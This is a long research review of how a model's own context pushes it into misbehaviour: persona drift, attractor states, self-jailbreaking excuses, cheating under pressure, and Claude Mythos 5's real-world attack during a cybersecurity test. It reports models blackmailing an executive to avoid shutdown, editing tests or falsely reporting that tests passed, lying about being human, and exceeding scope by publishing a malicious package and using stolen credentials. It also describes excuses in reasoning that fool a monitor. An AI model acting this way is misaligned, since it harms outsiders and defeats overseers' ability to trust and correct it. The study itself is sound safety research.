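| Neutral user messages | 10% | 30% |
| Delusional user messages | 35% | 80% |

The full conversation raises the rate from 10% to 80%, an increase of 70 percentage points. Making only the assistant's replies neutral removes 45 of those points (64%), and making only the user's messages neutral removes 50 (71%). The two shares add up to more than 100% because each side strengthens the other's effect, so no single percentage would describe the user's part in the spiral. Developers can change the model's replies but not the user's messages, so the 45-point figure is the relevant one for estimating the benefit of a better history of replies.

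## Role-play and drift away from the assistant character

In February 2023, Microsoft began publicly testing a chatbot in its Bing search engine, and within two weeks the company had to shorten everyone's conversations. Prakash (2023) reported in Fortune that the chatbot wrote that it felt "betrayed and angry" when a user turned out to be a journalist. When a New York Times reporter asked about its inner desires, it told him it loved him and wrote, "You're married, but you love me," according to *Bing Unbound*, a roundup of such exchanges.

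Microsoft vice president Jordi Ribas wrote that very long chats could "confuse the underlying chat model", Fortune (2023) reported. The company also said that its Bing chatbot could lose track of which question it was answering and sometimes copied the tone of the user's questions, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft admits long conversations with Bing’s ChatGPT mode can send it haywire*. Microsoft therefore limited each chat to five turns, a turn being one question and one answer. After the fifth, the chatbot started a new session without the earlier text. According to Microsoft figures quoted by Search Engine Land, most users found their answer within five turns, and only about 1% of chats had 50 or more messages. The company soon raised the limit to six turns.

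Microsoft cited the length of the chat and the user's tone in its explanation, but not the chatbot's own earlier statements. A new session removes all three, so the cap could not show which of them mattered. Long chats were probably not the whole problem. Fortune also describes an exchange from November 2022, before the public test, in which a user reported that the chatbot "became rude" after he compared it to a robot named Sofia.

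Researchers use the term persona drift for a model's gradual move away from the assistant character that developers trained it to present. One common explanation is that the model pays less attention to the system prompt as the rest of the text grows. Li and colleagues suggested this in 2024, according to *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026), after finding that copies of Llama 2 70B talking to each other strayed from their instructions within eight rounds. If this is right, any long text could cause drift, whether or not the model wrote it.

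### Finding the assistant's direction

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for the assistant character inside three open models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They worked with activations, the numbers that a model computes internally as it processes each token. The activations at one layer of the model form a long list, or vector, which one can picture as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. The team measured where this point lies when a model plays different characters:

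1. They wrote system prompts for 275 roles, such as consultant, jester and ghost, and had each model answer the same 240 questions in every role.
2. Another model judged whether each answer was in character, and the team discarded those that were not.
3. They averaged the activations over the remaining answers for each role.
4. They had the model answer the same questions as its ordinary self and averaged those activations too.
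5. They subtracted the average of the roles from the average for the ordinary assistant.

With $\bar h_{\text{assistant}}$ for the assistant's average and $\bar h_r$ for the average of role $r$, the result is

$$v=\bar h_{\text{assistant}}-\frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\bar h_r$$

where $R$ is the number of roles. This direction $v$ is the Assistant Axis. The projection $\langle h,v\rangle$ of a reply's activations $h$ onto it gives the reply's position, and a higher value means that the model is closer to its usual character.

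Subtracting two averages can produce an axis that isn't meaningful, so the team checked this one. They separately computed the direction along which the roles differed most from each other, and it was similar to the axis in all three models. Evaluators, reviewers and consultants were near the assistant's end of that direction, and bards, ghosts and tricksters were near the other end.

They also found that pushing the activations along the axis while the models were writing changed the models' behavior. When they told Qwen to act as an economist and asked where it came from, it normally named the company that developed it. When they pushed it away from the assistant's end, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. When they pushed Llama and Gemma further, those models wrote mystical, poetic prose.

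### Therapy, philosophy and code

Lu and colleagues studied how models move relative to the assistant character during a conversation, using other models to play the user. They ran 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects. All three tested models stayed close to the assistant character when they helped with code or writing, but drifted far from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about the nature of AI, whichever model played the user.

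Replies far from the assistant's end tended to come right after messages in which users pressed the model to reflect on itself, demanded a description of its experience, asked it to write in a particular voice, or confided something painful. The reporter's question about Bing's inner desires was this kind of message, although nobody has measured Bing's activations.

In one test conversation, a simulated user in distress grew attached to Llama. The model's replies were cautious at first, but it later wrote that it had "never interacted with anyone like you before". By the end, Llama endorsed the user's idea of leaving the world behind.

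### Harmful replies, and a limit on drift

Lu and colleagues then tested whether distance from the assistant character is correlated with harmful behavior. They asked Qwen and the other models to play a role and answer a harmless question in the first turn, then asked a harmful question in the second, such as how to make a ransomware attack succeed. The further the first reply was from the assistant character, the more often the second reply was harmful. The correlation was between 0.39 and 0.52, so distance accounted for roughly 15% to 27% of the variation.

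Models playing a demon gave more harmful replies than models playing an angel, although the two characters are about equally far from the assistant. The request to play the role was also still in the context at the second turn. The correlation therefore cannot show that the model's first reply caused the second.

The team's remedy, activation capping, sets a floor $\tau$ for the position and corrects any activations that fall below it:

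$$h \leftarrow h - v\cdot\min(\langle h,v\rangle-\tau,\,0)$$

Suppose $v$ has length 1 and the floor is 5. The formula leaves a position of 7 unchanged and raises a position of 3 to 5 by adding $2v$. The team applied the formula at several layers at once, with the floor close to the average position of ordinary assistant replies.

Capping cut harmful replies by nearly 60% on prompts that tell a model to play a character willing to help with harmful requests. It didn't lower overall scores on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Without capping, these prompts succeeded 65% to 88% of the time, so roughly three in ten would still work with it. The figures probably overstate the benefit somewhat, because the team chose the best of many settings partly by their results on these same tests. The study didn't test any leading models or any that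 used reasoning.

When the team replayed the conversation with the distressed user, the capped Llama recognized the signs of suicidal thoughts and suggested contact with other people. The user's messages were the same in both versions, but capping changed Llama's earlier replies as well as its activations, so it is unclear from the replay how much the better history helped.

### The latest message or the conversation so far

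If a model's own text were the main cause of drift, the model's position should depend heavily on its earlier replies. To find out what predicted the position, Lu and colleagues converted about 15,000 user messages into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. The latest user message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the position of the next reply, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. They concluded that the position depends mostly on the latest message and less on the model's previous position.

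Lu and colleagues' finding that the user's message predicts the model's next reply is some evidence against the idea that the model's own replies steadily push it away from the assistant character. The evidence is limited because the analysis did not include the model's earlier replies as a predictor, so it cannot show how much they would have added. The simulated user was also responding to those replies. If a model hints that it has feelings and the user asks about them, the user's question will predict the next answer well, even though the model raised the subject. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the user's message depends on the conversation. Part of the prediction may also come from the subject alone, since a message about grief is easy to distinguish from one about code.

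In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) stopped a recording of a real coding session of 1,242 user turns at 12 points and asked 23 models a few unrelated questions, such as which programming language they liked best. A model might say it had no preferences after meaningless filler of the same length, but choose Python and explain why after the real session. Scores for how much the answers sounded like the trained assistant, on a scale from 0 to 3, differed by at least 0.3 between the two conditions for 17 of the models.

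Several details suggest that the models were not gradually talking themselves out of character:

- The shift was present at the earliest point measured and did not grow steadily.
- Shuffled sessions and sessions on unrelated work had about the same effect as the real one, so the exact sequence of replies mattered little.
- Compaction made almost no difference. Over 169 compactions in 57 sessions, the average change was 0.03 points.
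- A short exchange of about 78 tokens, reminding the model that it was an AI assistant without preferences, brought most models back to the usual style.

The last result fits the finding that recent messages have the most influence. But Claude had written the replies in the session, so the other companies' models were not responding to their own earlier outputs, and the study did not test all 23 models on their own text. The size of the effect is also uncertain. When five models judged answers from the larger set of sessions, they disagreed even about whether the average shift was toward or away from the assistant. Naming a favorite programming language is also harmless, and the practical problems that Ding and colleagues found were longer answers and broken formatting rules.

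### Two copies of Claude

When two copies of the same model talk to each other, they receive almost no outside input. Anthropic described such conversations in its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, a report on the model's abilities and risks. The company connected two copies so that each received the other's replies as input. It gave them no task, only an open-ended prompt such as "You have complete freedom".

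In 90% to 100% of the conversations, the copies soon began discussing consciousness or their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely and used increasingly spiritual or poetic language. By 30 turns, most conversations had turned to themes such as cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit words, emoji or blank space to represent silence. Across 200 conversations of 30 turns, the word "consciousness" appeared in every one, about 96 times on average. One conversation contained 2,725 spiral emoji. Anthropic called this the "spiritual bliss" attractor. In mathematics, an attractor is a state toward which a system tends to move. Anthropic wrote that it had not intentionally trained the model to behave this way.

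No user supplied the subject, so the spiritual content must have come from the model's weights, the opening prompt and chance. In *The Claude Bliss Attractor*, Scott Alexander argues that a bias too small to notice in one output can grow large when a model repeatedly builds on what it has written. If spiritual language makes up 1% of the first message and its share grows by a tenth each turn, it makes up 17% after 30 turns. These numbers are invented, but the explanation fits one of Anthropic's observations. Copies that could end the conversation usually did so after about seven turns, when they had discussed consciousness and thanked each other but had not reached the spiritual stage.

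The same drift appeared within 50 turns in about 13% of automated safety tests, even though the model had a specific task or role. In one test, the drift took Claude away from a harmful plan: it began by planning a hidden criminal-style network with cryptocurrency laundering and ended by writing Buddhist phrases.

### What other models talk about

Later experiments found that the end state depends strongly on the model. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had copies of the same model debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns. The debates began in similar ways, but each model ended in its own style regardless of topic. When different models debated each other, Claude Haiku 4.5 tended to pull its partners toward its own habits, such as commenting on the conversation itself, while GPT-4.1 nano was easily influenced.

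In the post *models have some pretty funny attractor states*, copies of GPT-5.2 kept improving a planning document. A commenter tried GPT-4o, which is the model in most of the logs from users harmed by chatbots, and got long plans for consulting stakeholders. Another commenter posted an exchange in which GPT-4o wrote mystical prose to a chatbot character that was already writing that way. These are single examples, but they suggest that GPT-4o turned to mysticism only when its partner or the opening encouraged it.

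The bliss state has also appeared in models from other companies. In *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) ran five 60-message conversations for each of seven models. Qwen3 235B, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached the state in the first half of the conversation and stayed there. Grok 4.3, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly did not.

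Newer Claude models behave differently. The online summary *Section 7* reports that in Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, uncertainty was the most common subject and 55% of conversations ended in coherent loops about the conversation itself. A companion page, *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, lists consciousness as the main subject in only about 35% of Claude Opus 4's conversations. This is consistent with the 2025 figure, because a conversation can discuss consciousness without it being the main subject.

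Lopez-Sola and colleagues also tested how these conversations affect safety. They put each finished conversation in the model's context, with its own messages in its own turns, and then made harmful requests. Safe replies became more common in every model that had room to improve. Only Grok also became much more likely to refuse harmless requests. The spiritual content may have contributed little to the improvement, since a conversation about arithmetic also made DeepSeek safer. But the result shows that a model's own text can lead it far from the assistant character without making it more likely to comply with harmful requests.

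### A story with usable instructions

Role-play can lead to harm because people can use advice from a story in real life. In one of Lu and colleagues' test conversations, the user's first message told Qwen 3 32B to play an information broker who helps people trade on companies' secrets. Qwen agreed, and then consistently answered requests for unethical information.

The user set up the fiction only once, at the beginning. Because the model infers a writer's character from the text, every later reply in character added to the evidence that a broker was writing. Questions about the broker's background, which Qwen had to answer with invented details, moved it further from the assistant character.

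Despite its earlier answers in the role, Qwen's position gradually returned to the assistant's range when the user went on to ask ordinary questions, such as how a hobby investor should do research. When the user then asked about getting a fake passport, Qwen refused in half of the repeated runs. The context still contained the original instruction and all of Qwen's unethical replies, so either could explain the runs in which it helped. With activation capping, Qwen still accepted the role, but it refused the harmful requests or suggested legal alternatives.

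### A character from the start?

*The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) attributes to Shanahan and colleagues (2023) the idea that a language model plays whatever character its context specifies. On this view, the polite assistant is already a role, and a model that drifts away from it is switching to another, so Bing's anger would be what an offended character might write. Lu and colleagues found some support for this in models that had not yet had chat training. When pushed toward the assistant's end of the axis, these models more often described themselves as people in helpful professions, such as therapists and consultants. Chat training seems to have built the assistant partly from characters the model had already learned.

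The view helps predict drift because it directs attention to the character that a text suggests. Drift can still cause harm when the model is only playing a role. A fake passport is just as illegal if a fictional broker explained how to get it, and a suicidal user can act on encouragement from any character. The view also doesn't excuse Bing in particular, because it holds that a model is playing a role even when it correctly fixes a program or refuses to help with a crime.

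Fiction also requires that both sides know it is fiction. In the comments on *models have some pretty funny attractor states*, the person who ran one experiment described a conversation between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 in which one copy announced that it had been a human facilitator throughout. He continued the conversation and asked whether it had really been a human all along. Claude said yes, and admitted to being Claude only when told to answer directly. He thought it might have been role-playing, but he had not asked for role-play, and Claude answered his question falsely. He had seen this only once. Another commenter suspected a formatting error, because the announcement began with the label that marks a human's turn.

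## Reasoning that leads a model into misconduct

A reasoning model writes out its working before it answers, so its own earlier text can influence it within a single reply. If the working contains an excuse for a harmful act, that excuse is in the context when the model writes its answer. But the excuse may not affect the answer, because the model's weights may already favor the harmful act and produce the excuse as a by-product. In that case, deleting the excuse would not change the answer. Researchers have found many such excuses but have tested only some of them for an effect on the answer.

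### Innocent readings of harmful requests

A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get around a model's safety training. Yong and Bach (2025), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, found that some reasoning models get around their own safety training without such a prompt. When a user makes a plainly harmful request, the model generates an innocent reason to help as it reasons. Its reasoning may include guesses, unsupported by the request, that the user has a professional or educational purpose, that the question is hypothetical or for a story, that helping would do some good, or that a legal exception applies.

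Yong and Bach tested nine open models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, including versions of DeepSeek-R1, Microsoft's Phi-4-mini-reasoning and Nvidia's Nemotron. Developers had further trained ordinary models on mathematics, science or code to produce them. The s1.1 models received this further training on only 1,000 examples, and Yong and Bach found none of the common excuse phrases in those examples.

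On 313 harmful requests, the original models gave unsafe answers less than 5% of the time. After the reasoning training, the rates were between 60% and 95%. A mostly unhelpful answer counted as unsafe if it included one useful detail. Depending on the model, 20% to 60% of the unsafe answers came after reasoning that contained at least one excuse. GPT-5 identified the excuses, and its labels closely matched the researchers' own on 250 examples.

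The models could still recognize harmful requests. In more than 85% of the self-jailbreaking cases, they noted in their reasoning that the request was harmful or illegal. When Yong and Bach asked directly whether the requests were safe, the models answered correctly 95% to 99% of the time.

To measure the effect of an excuse, the researchers tracked s1.1-7B's activations along two directions, one for compliance and one for the perceived harmfulness of the request, in 102 cases they had labeled by hand. For comparison, they had the model rewrite each excuse until it was no longer an excuse, keeping all the earlier text the same. The excuses raised the compliance score by 3.1 on average and lowered the harmfulness score by 2.9. The replacement sentences changed the compliance score by −0.2 and the harmfulness score by 0.1.

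This comparison measured only activations, so it didn't show whether the excuses changed the model's final answers. But in another experiment, Yong and Bach pushed the activations toward "harmful" right after an excuse, and the model refused more often. Together, the experiments suggest that an excuse makes a request seem less harmful to the model, which makes the model more likely to help.

The problem starts before the excuse, however. At the last token of the request, before s1.1-7B had written any reasoning, its compliance score was already strongly positive, while the original model's was strongly negative. The reasoning training had made the model more inclined to comply, and the excuses increased that inclination.

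Yong and Bach retrained s1.1-7B with 50 added examples of careful reasoning about safety, and its rate of unsafe answers fell from 80.2% to 4.9%. Its mathematics and science scores did not fall. A Llama model's rate of unsafe answers fell from 81.7% to 8.1%. The training worked less well against prompts that people had written to trick models, to which the retrained s1.1-7B still gave unsafe answers 19.7% of the time.

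### Rewarding a conclusion

The excuses in s1.1 appeared after training unrelated to harmful requests. In *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, Howe and Carroll (2025) instead trained Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small open model, toward a particular kind of answer and then told it to give the opposite kind.

1. The model answered each training question 16 times, writing its reasoning before each answer.
2. A scoring program rewarded one kind of answer. For harmful requests it rewarded compliance. For questions about money and similar choices it rewarded, for example, the safe option over the risky one.
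3. Training made answers like the highest-scoring one more likely and answers like the lowest-scoring one less likely. This continued for ten rounds.
4. On new questions, the researchers added a "constitution", a list of principles that called for the opposite behavior.

As training went on, the models followed the constitution less and did more of what Howe and Carroll call motivated reasoning, a term from psychology for reasoning toward a conclusion one already wants. One model argued that writing a racist essay would be good for society because it would make people angry and so help combat racism. Nobody had rewarded the models for such arguments. Models trained to prefer safety and models trained to prefer risk both interpreted the constitution as supporting the preference they had learned, so their training determined which conclusion they argued for.

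Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite scored how motivated the reasoning was, from 1 to 5. Its score was within one point of a researcher's on 46 of 50 examples. The main test made motivated reasoning more likely because the model had to say which answer it thought was right before working through the principles. It then had to reconcile the principles with that answer, much as ChatGPT invented factors after wrongly saying that a number was not prime. With a stricter prompt that left out this step, the models followed the constitution more often, but in most settings they still followed it less as training went on.

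The reasoning could also mislead another model. Howe and Carroll used the original Llama 3 8B Instruct as a monitor to check whether answers followed the constitution. In a growing number of cases, it correctly flagged a violation when given only the answer but approved the same answer when also given the reasoning. The larger Gemini model made this mistake on at most 2 of 60 examples.

So this reasoning can change the judgment of a model similar to the one that wrote it, but that does not establish that it changed the answer of the model that wrote it. The questions were easy enough to answer without reasoning, and training had already given the model a preference. Howe and Carroll ran each experiment once, on one small model, and did not test whether removing or changing the reasoning would change the answer. Biased reasoning can also continue through a long agent task, as it did when Claude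 Mythos 5 attacked outside systems.

### Repeated failure and desperation

Models also cheat after repeated failure, and researchers have looked for the cause in the models' activations. In 2026, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic used stories depicting emotions to identify directions in Claude Sonnet 4.5 for 171 emotion concepts, such as desperation and calm. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic discovers "functional emotions" in Claude that influence its behavior*, they then gave the model programming tasks that it could pass only by cheating. In one, it had to add up a list of numbers within an impossibly short time. As its attempts failed, activation along the desperation direction rose until the model found a pattern in the test cases and wrote a shortcut that worked only for lists with that pattern.

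The team then steered the model by adding or subtracting these directions. Adding desperation made cheating more common, and adding calm made it rarer. Steering had a similar effect in a blackmail test, where the model learned that an executive who was about to shut it down was having an affair. Goldenberg and Gross (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, report that blackmail rose from 22% to 72% when the team added desperation and suppressed calm, and fell to 0% when it did the reverse. The team tested an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the released model rarely blackmails anyone in the test.

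When desperation was added, Claude sometimes cheated while its written reasoning stayed calm and methodical. It also cheated when calm was reduced, but then it wrote in capital letters and had outbursts. Claude could therefore cheat without writing anything that sounded desperate, and someone who read only its reasoning could have missed the state driving the cheating.

In *Breaking Bad*, Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tested a related idea in three open models. They derived a direction for "task badness" from 1,774 stories in which everyday jobs, such as tuning a piano, went well or badly. The stories contained no cheating, and the researchers told the models not to use emotional words or say directly how the job was going.

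To check that the direction tracked failure, they first gave the models the output of a failing test, followed by a sentence giving the number of times the fix had failed and the number of seconds the test had taken. Task badness rose with the number of failures, up to about ten, but not with the number of seconds. Stating the number of failures in the context was enough to raise it, even though the model had not made that many failed attempts.

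ImpossibleBench is a set of coding tasks with contradictory tests that no honest solution can pass. When Qwen3.6-27B worked on these tasks, measured task badness rose over the ten turns before the model cheated, usually by editing a test it had been told not to touch. Task badness barely changed in the runs without cheating. After the model cheated, it fell almost to the level of runs on solvable tasks. But the level alone did not determine whether the model cheated, since 73% of the runs without cheating also reached the level at which others cheated.

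Steering gave these cheating rates, with different doses for each model:

| Model and test | Task badness subtracted | No steering | Task badness added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B, first impossible task | 39% | 97% | – |
| Qwen3.6-27B, second impossible task | – | 41% | 87% |
| Gemma-4-31B, impossible task | 20% | 42% | 56% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, solvable problems with a forbidden answer function | 4.0% | 18.7% | 16.5% |

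On Qwen's first task, subtracting the same amount of desperation lowered cheating only to 64%, and a random direction had no effect. The results for the other models were weaker. Adding task badness did not make GPT-OSS-20B cheat more, and the level of task badness did not distinguish runs that cheated from those that failed honestly. Steering Gemma had no effect on another test, where it could copy a competitor's work and the rules were unclear.

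Without steering, Qwen's rise along this direction before cheating was about a tenth of the dose that raised its cheating rate to 87%, so Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues think the direction explains only part of ordinary cheating. When the researchers doubled the dose that had cut Qwen's cheating to 39%, Qwen stopped cheating, but in 13 of 20 runs it repeatedly reported that a failing test had passed.

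### Emotion or situation?

Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, argues that the direction labeled "desperation" may track the model's situation, such as having few options left, rather than an emotion. People describe such situations in emotional language, so a direction derived from emotional stories would pick them up too. In a test that Anthropic ran on Claude Mythos Preview, the desperation signal rose while the model attempted an impossible proof and fell when it settled on a trivial trick. Signals for hope and satisfaction then rose as it presented the proof, which was wrong. Peiris thinks these changes are better explained by the model having found a way forward than by emotions driving its conduct.

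The results from Qwen fit either reading. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues split task badness into a part that overlapped with 53 emotion directions and a part that did not. Subtracting the emotional part lowered cheating from 97% to 33%, while subtracting the rest lowered it to 70%. This favors the emotion reading, but on Peiris's account the emotion directions also contain information about the situation. The difference between the two readings matters for monitoring. In other Mythos Preview tests, directions for positive emotions made destructive actions more common and directions for negative emotions made them rarer, so a monitor that watched only for desperation would miss some misconduct.

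On either reading, it is unclear how much the model's history of failed attempts contributes. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) reports that most of the five models it tested cheated more as games became harder, for example when the models had fewer guesses in the word game Wordle. A harder game produces more failures, but it also makes honest success less likely from the start. Restarting the model on the same task with the failed attempts removed from its context would help separate the effect of past failures from that of difficulty, but the steering experiments did not do this.

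### Does the stated motive matter?

A model's reasoning often includes a motive for what it does next, and resampling can test whether the motive had any effect. Macar and colleagues ran this test on blackmail, using a scenario much like Anthropic's. They took 20 chains of reasoning that ended in blackmail from each of four open models and sorted the sentences by type. Some sentences stated a motive, such as the model's own survival, while others identified leverage over the executive or planned what to do.

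They measured each sentence's effect by comparing the actions that followed it with those in restarts where its idea never returned. With $S_i$ for the sentence, $T_j$ for the sentence at position $j$ in a new continuation and $A$ for the final action, the effect is the Kullback–Leibler divergence

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\Big[\,p\big(A \mid T_j \not\approx S_i \text{ for all } j \ge i\big)\ \Big\|\ p\big(A \mid S_i\big)\Big]$$

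The sign $\not\approx$ means "does not have a similar meaning to". The possible actions ranged from accepting the shutdown to explicit blackmail.

Sentences about self-preservation had almost no effect. Their average effect was only 0.001 to 0.003, which would be a change of about two to four percentage points for a yes-or-no outcome near 50%. They were also the easiest type to remove, disappearing after one to four restarts. Planning sentences were harder to remove and had larger effects. A simpler measure, which allowed the idea to return later, had shown little difference between the types.

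This is good evidence that the stated motive mostly accompanied the decision rather than caused it. It is weaker evidence about the motive itself, because deleting a sentence about survival leaves the emails about the shutdown in the prompt, and the model could respond to those without mentioning them. A model that has just written that it will threaten the executive is already close to doing it, so the planning result does not show why it chose that plan. All of these results come from a single scenario.

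### Excuses as causes

The best evidence that reasoning can cause misconduct comes from experiments that change the text without changing the model's weights. Yong and Bach added excuses written by s1.1-7B to harmful requests. The excuses got past the safety training of the original Qwen model, which had received no reasoning training, and of models from other families. This isn't an exact test of how excuses work in a model's own reasoning, because an excuse in a request looks like information from the user. In the model's reasoning, it is a guess about someone who has said nothing of the kind, and the model is mistaken if it gives that guess as much weight as the user's word.

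Excuses in a model's reasoning are neither necessary nor sufficient for an unsafe answer. In each model, at least 40% of the unsafe answers came without a detected excuse. After safety training, about 37% of s1.1-7B's safe answers still had an excuse in the reasoning. The effect of an excuse therefore depends on the model's weights.

A bias that began elsewhere can also affect a model's decisions through its reasoning. Macar and colleagues had Qwen3-8B decide whether to interview job applicants, changing only the name on the résumé. The name affected which sentences appeared in the model's reasoning, such as those about whether the applicant was overqualified. Differences in these sentences statistically accounted for, on average, 77.5% of the gap in interview decisions between Black women and White men. That estimate is a correlation, but resampling confirmed that some of these sentences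 did change the decision. The bias could affect decisions this way without the reasoning mentioning race or sex.

When a model cheats under pressure, the evidence suggests that its internal state matters more than its written argument. At moderate doses in either direction, Qwen's output identified the contradiction between the tests and, when it cheated, gave similar excuses, such as a typo in the test. The runs differed in how long Qwen kept trying honest fixes before it cheated, so its written diagnosis alone cannot explain the difference in cheating.

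Howe and Carroll's findings are consistent with reasoning that accompanies a decision without causing it, but they don't rule out a causal role. A researcher could test for one by resampling the trained model from the start of its first excuse, keeping only continuations that apply the constitution honestly, and checking whether the answer changes. If the model still gives the answer it learned in training, the excuse was not needed to produce that answer.

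## Claude Mythos 5 in two cybersecurity tests

In 2026 Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 attacked real people and companies during two cybersecurity tests, while writing that the targets were simulated. Its excuses resembled those researchers had found in smaller models, but one run lasted almost 1,900 actions, so excuses and plans built up in its context. Anthropic and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had full records of the runs and could restart the model from points within the runs to test how much this text contributed to the attacks.

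Both tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a practice network and find a hidden piece of data, the "flag". The testers had switched off the safeguards that normally block cyberattacks so they could measure what the model could do.

### A package on the real internet

Irregular, an outside testing company, built the exercise that Anthropic used. The prompt stated that Mythos 5 had no internet access, but a configuration error had given it access. The prompt also set no limits on where the model could look for the flag.

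Mythos 5 found a document about a Python package that someone at the fictional company regularly installed but nobody had registered on the PyPI repository. It planned to publish a malicious package under the package's name and wait for the target to install it. Anthropic is unsure whether the designers intended this solution, which would have harmed nobody in a sealed network.

Mythos 5 needed a PyPI account to publish the package. When it ran into the site's defenses against automated sign-ups, it wrote that this "smells like the REAL internet". It then reasoned that a real upload would be an attack on outsiders and "NOT okay", but decided that the internet was probably simulated. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), it gave two reasons. It did not recognize the organizations that vouched for the websites' identities,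 although these organizations were genuine, and the computers' clocks showed the year 2026, which was correct.

The model spent most of the run trying to get an account. It tried many email providers and looked for a phone number to register with, and for cryptocurrency to pay for one. It finally found a free email service that PyPI had not blocked.

Fifteen outside machines installed the package, which PyPI removed within an hour. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security companies, which install new packages in isolation to check them. One machine leaked login details, and Mythos 5 used them to enter its owner's live database. The model described these machines as scripted parts of the exercise.

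When Anthropic paused the record and asked about real-world effects, the model's answers changed over the run as follows:

| Action number | What was happening | Answers admitting possible real-world impact |
|---|---|---|
| 60–69 | Mythos 5 decides to publish the package | Peak of about 88% shortly afterward |
| 85–300 | It tries email providers | About 60% until action 170, about 15% by action 250 |
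| 300–560 | It looks for a phone number and money | Between 5% and 25% |
| About 870 | First compaction | Falls to near zero |
| 1,395–1,560 | It publishes the package and uses the stolen login details | Near zero |
| About 1,690 | Second compaction | Jumps to about 40%, then settles near 30% |
| Up to 1,881 | It prepares another malicious package | About 30% |

### Anthropic changes its explanation

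Anthropic published its first account on July 30, six days after it identified this incident and two others. It called them "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software that connects a model to its tools. AISI (2026) defines alignment as whether a model reliably acts as intended and respects its limits. According to the July account, Mythos 5 acted on a mistaken but arguably reasonable belief about where it was. Anthropic still wrote that the lengths the model went to "fall short of ideal behavior".

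In September Anthropic attributed the incidents to two forms of misalignment. One was biased reasoning, or reading evidence selectively to justify continuing a chosen course. The other was recklessness, a willingness to continue the task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic was most concerned about Mythos 5's run, although the model pursued only its assigned task and did not try to hide evidence of its actions.

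The two accounts lead to different predictions. If the model attacked because of an honest mistake, it should have stopped once it had good evidence that the internet was real. A biased or reckless model would have explained the evidence away, or accepted it and carried on.

### The same evidence without the excuses

Fresh copies of Mythos 5 judged 79% of the run's tool results to be signs of a real system. During the run itself, the model judged about 1% that way, described 72% as part of a simulation, and did not address the question for the other 27%. Even excluding that 27%, it judged less than 2% of the results to be signs of a real system.

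Either the model's earlier reasoning or the prompt's false claim about internet access could explain the gap. The false claim was there from the start, but the table shows that admissions of possible harm fell from 88% to 15% in fewer than 200 actions, so something that entered the context during those actions must explain the fall. Most tool results looked real to the fresh copies, which should have made admissions more common. The model's own plans and reasoning are therefore the most likely cause. The jumps at the compactions fit this explanation, but it is unclear which words in the summaries caused them.

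A test of Anthropic's monitoring software better isolates the effect of the reasoning. In the software's first stage, another model, Claude Opus 4.8, reads records of agents' work and flags sabotage and extreme recklessness. The monitor flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it saw the full record, and about 50% when Anthropic removed the reasoning but kept the instructions, commands and results. So the excuses could make an attack look harmless to a model that had no part in it. The test does not show how strongly the excuses influenced what Mythos 5 did next, because the monitor only judges actions.

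Mythos 5's answers also changed without any new evidence. When the model admitted some chance of real harm, Anthropic asked why it was continuing. In 56% of these cases, the model retracted the admission and said the environment was certainly simulated. It stopped or limited its actions in only 7%. In one exchange, it lowered its estimate of the chance that its target was real from 5% to 1% or 2% after being asked this question. It also admitted possible harm in 27% of answers when Anthropic described the question as a private note, compared with 13% otherwise. The answers therefore did not simply report a fixed belief, and Anthropic warns that they also depended on how it phrased its questions.

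Anthropic also looked for hidden doubts, using a tool that turns a model's activations into plain-language descriptions. Mythos 5 explicitly called its environment simulated in 234 actions. For 44 of these, the tool's descriptions indicated that the environment was real, although the model had written nothing like that nearby. The tool can invent details, and Anthropic treats this as weak evidence.

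### Stronger evidence, same actions

Anthropic then tested the July explanation more directly by restarting the run from two points and changing the latest tool results. The first point was action 58, when Mythos 5 was still exploring what it could reach, and the second was action 67, when it was about to commit to publishing the package. Anthropic added signs that the systems were real, such as genuine security certificates, to some versions and signs that they were fake to others.

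From action 67, Mythos 5 wrote in about 11% of runs that the internet might be real, and the added signs of reality raised that share to 88%. But it acted outside the practice network in about 45% of runs with or without the added signs. In one run it noted that the package index looked real, or like a very complete simulation, and added "proceeding regardless".

Mythos 5 changed its behavior more when a tool result stated outright that the host was live on the public internet. It then never uploaded the package by its original route, though in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to do so. Its belief about whether the internet was real therefore had some influence on its actions, but it stopped only when it was nearly certain. It had also never systematically tested that belief, even when its plan required it to search for money.

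These results are evidence against the explanation that Mythos 5 made an honest mistake. Writing that the internet might be real did not make Mythos 5 less likely to act, so its excuse that the internet was simulated probably did not keep the attack going.

### The momentum effect

Anthropic suspected that Mythos 5 continued mainly because it was already following that course of action. To test this, Anthropic restarted the model near its harmful actions and inserted a user message stating that only systems named in the task were in scope. When the message came last in the context, the model stopped in 90% of replays. It stopped in 55% when one turn of its own activity followed the message, 45% when two turns did, and 40% when three did. Without the message, it never stopped. Anthropic calls this a "momentum effect" and found the same pattern in Claude Opus 4.7 and the unreleased research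 model that had broken into outside systems.

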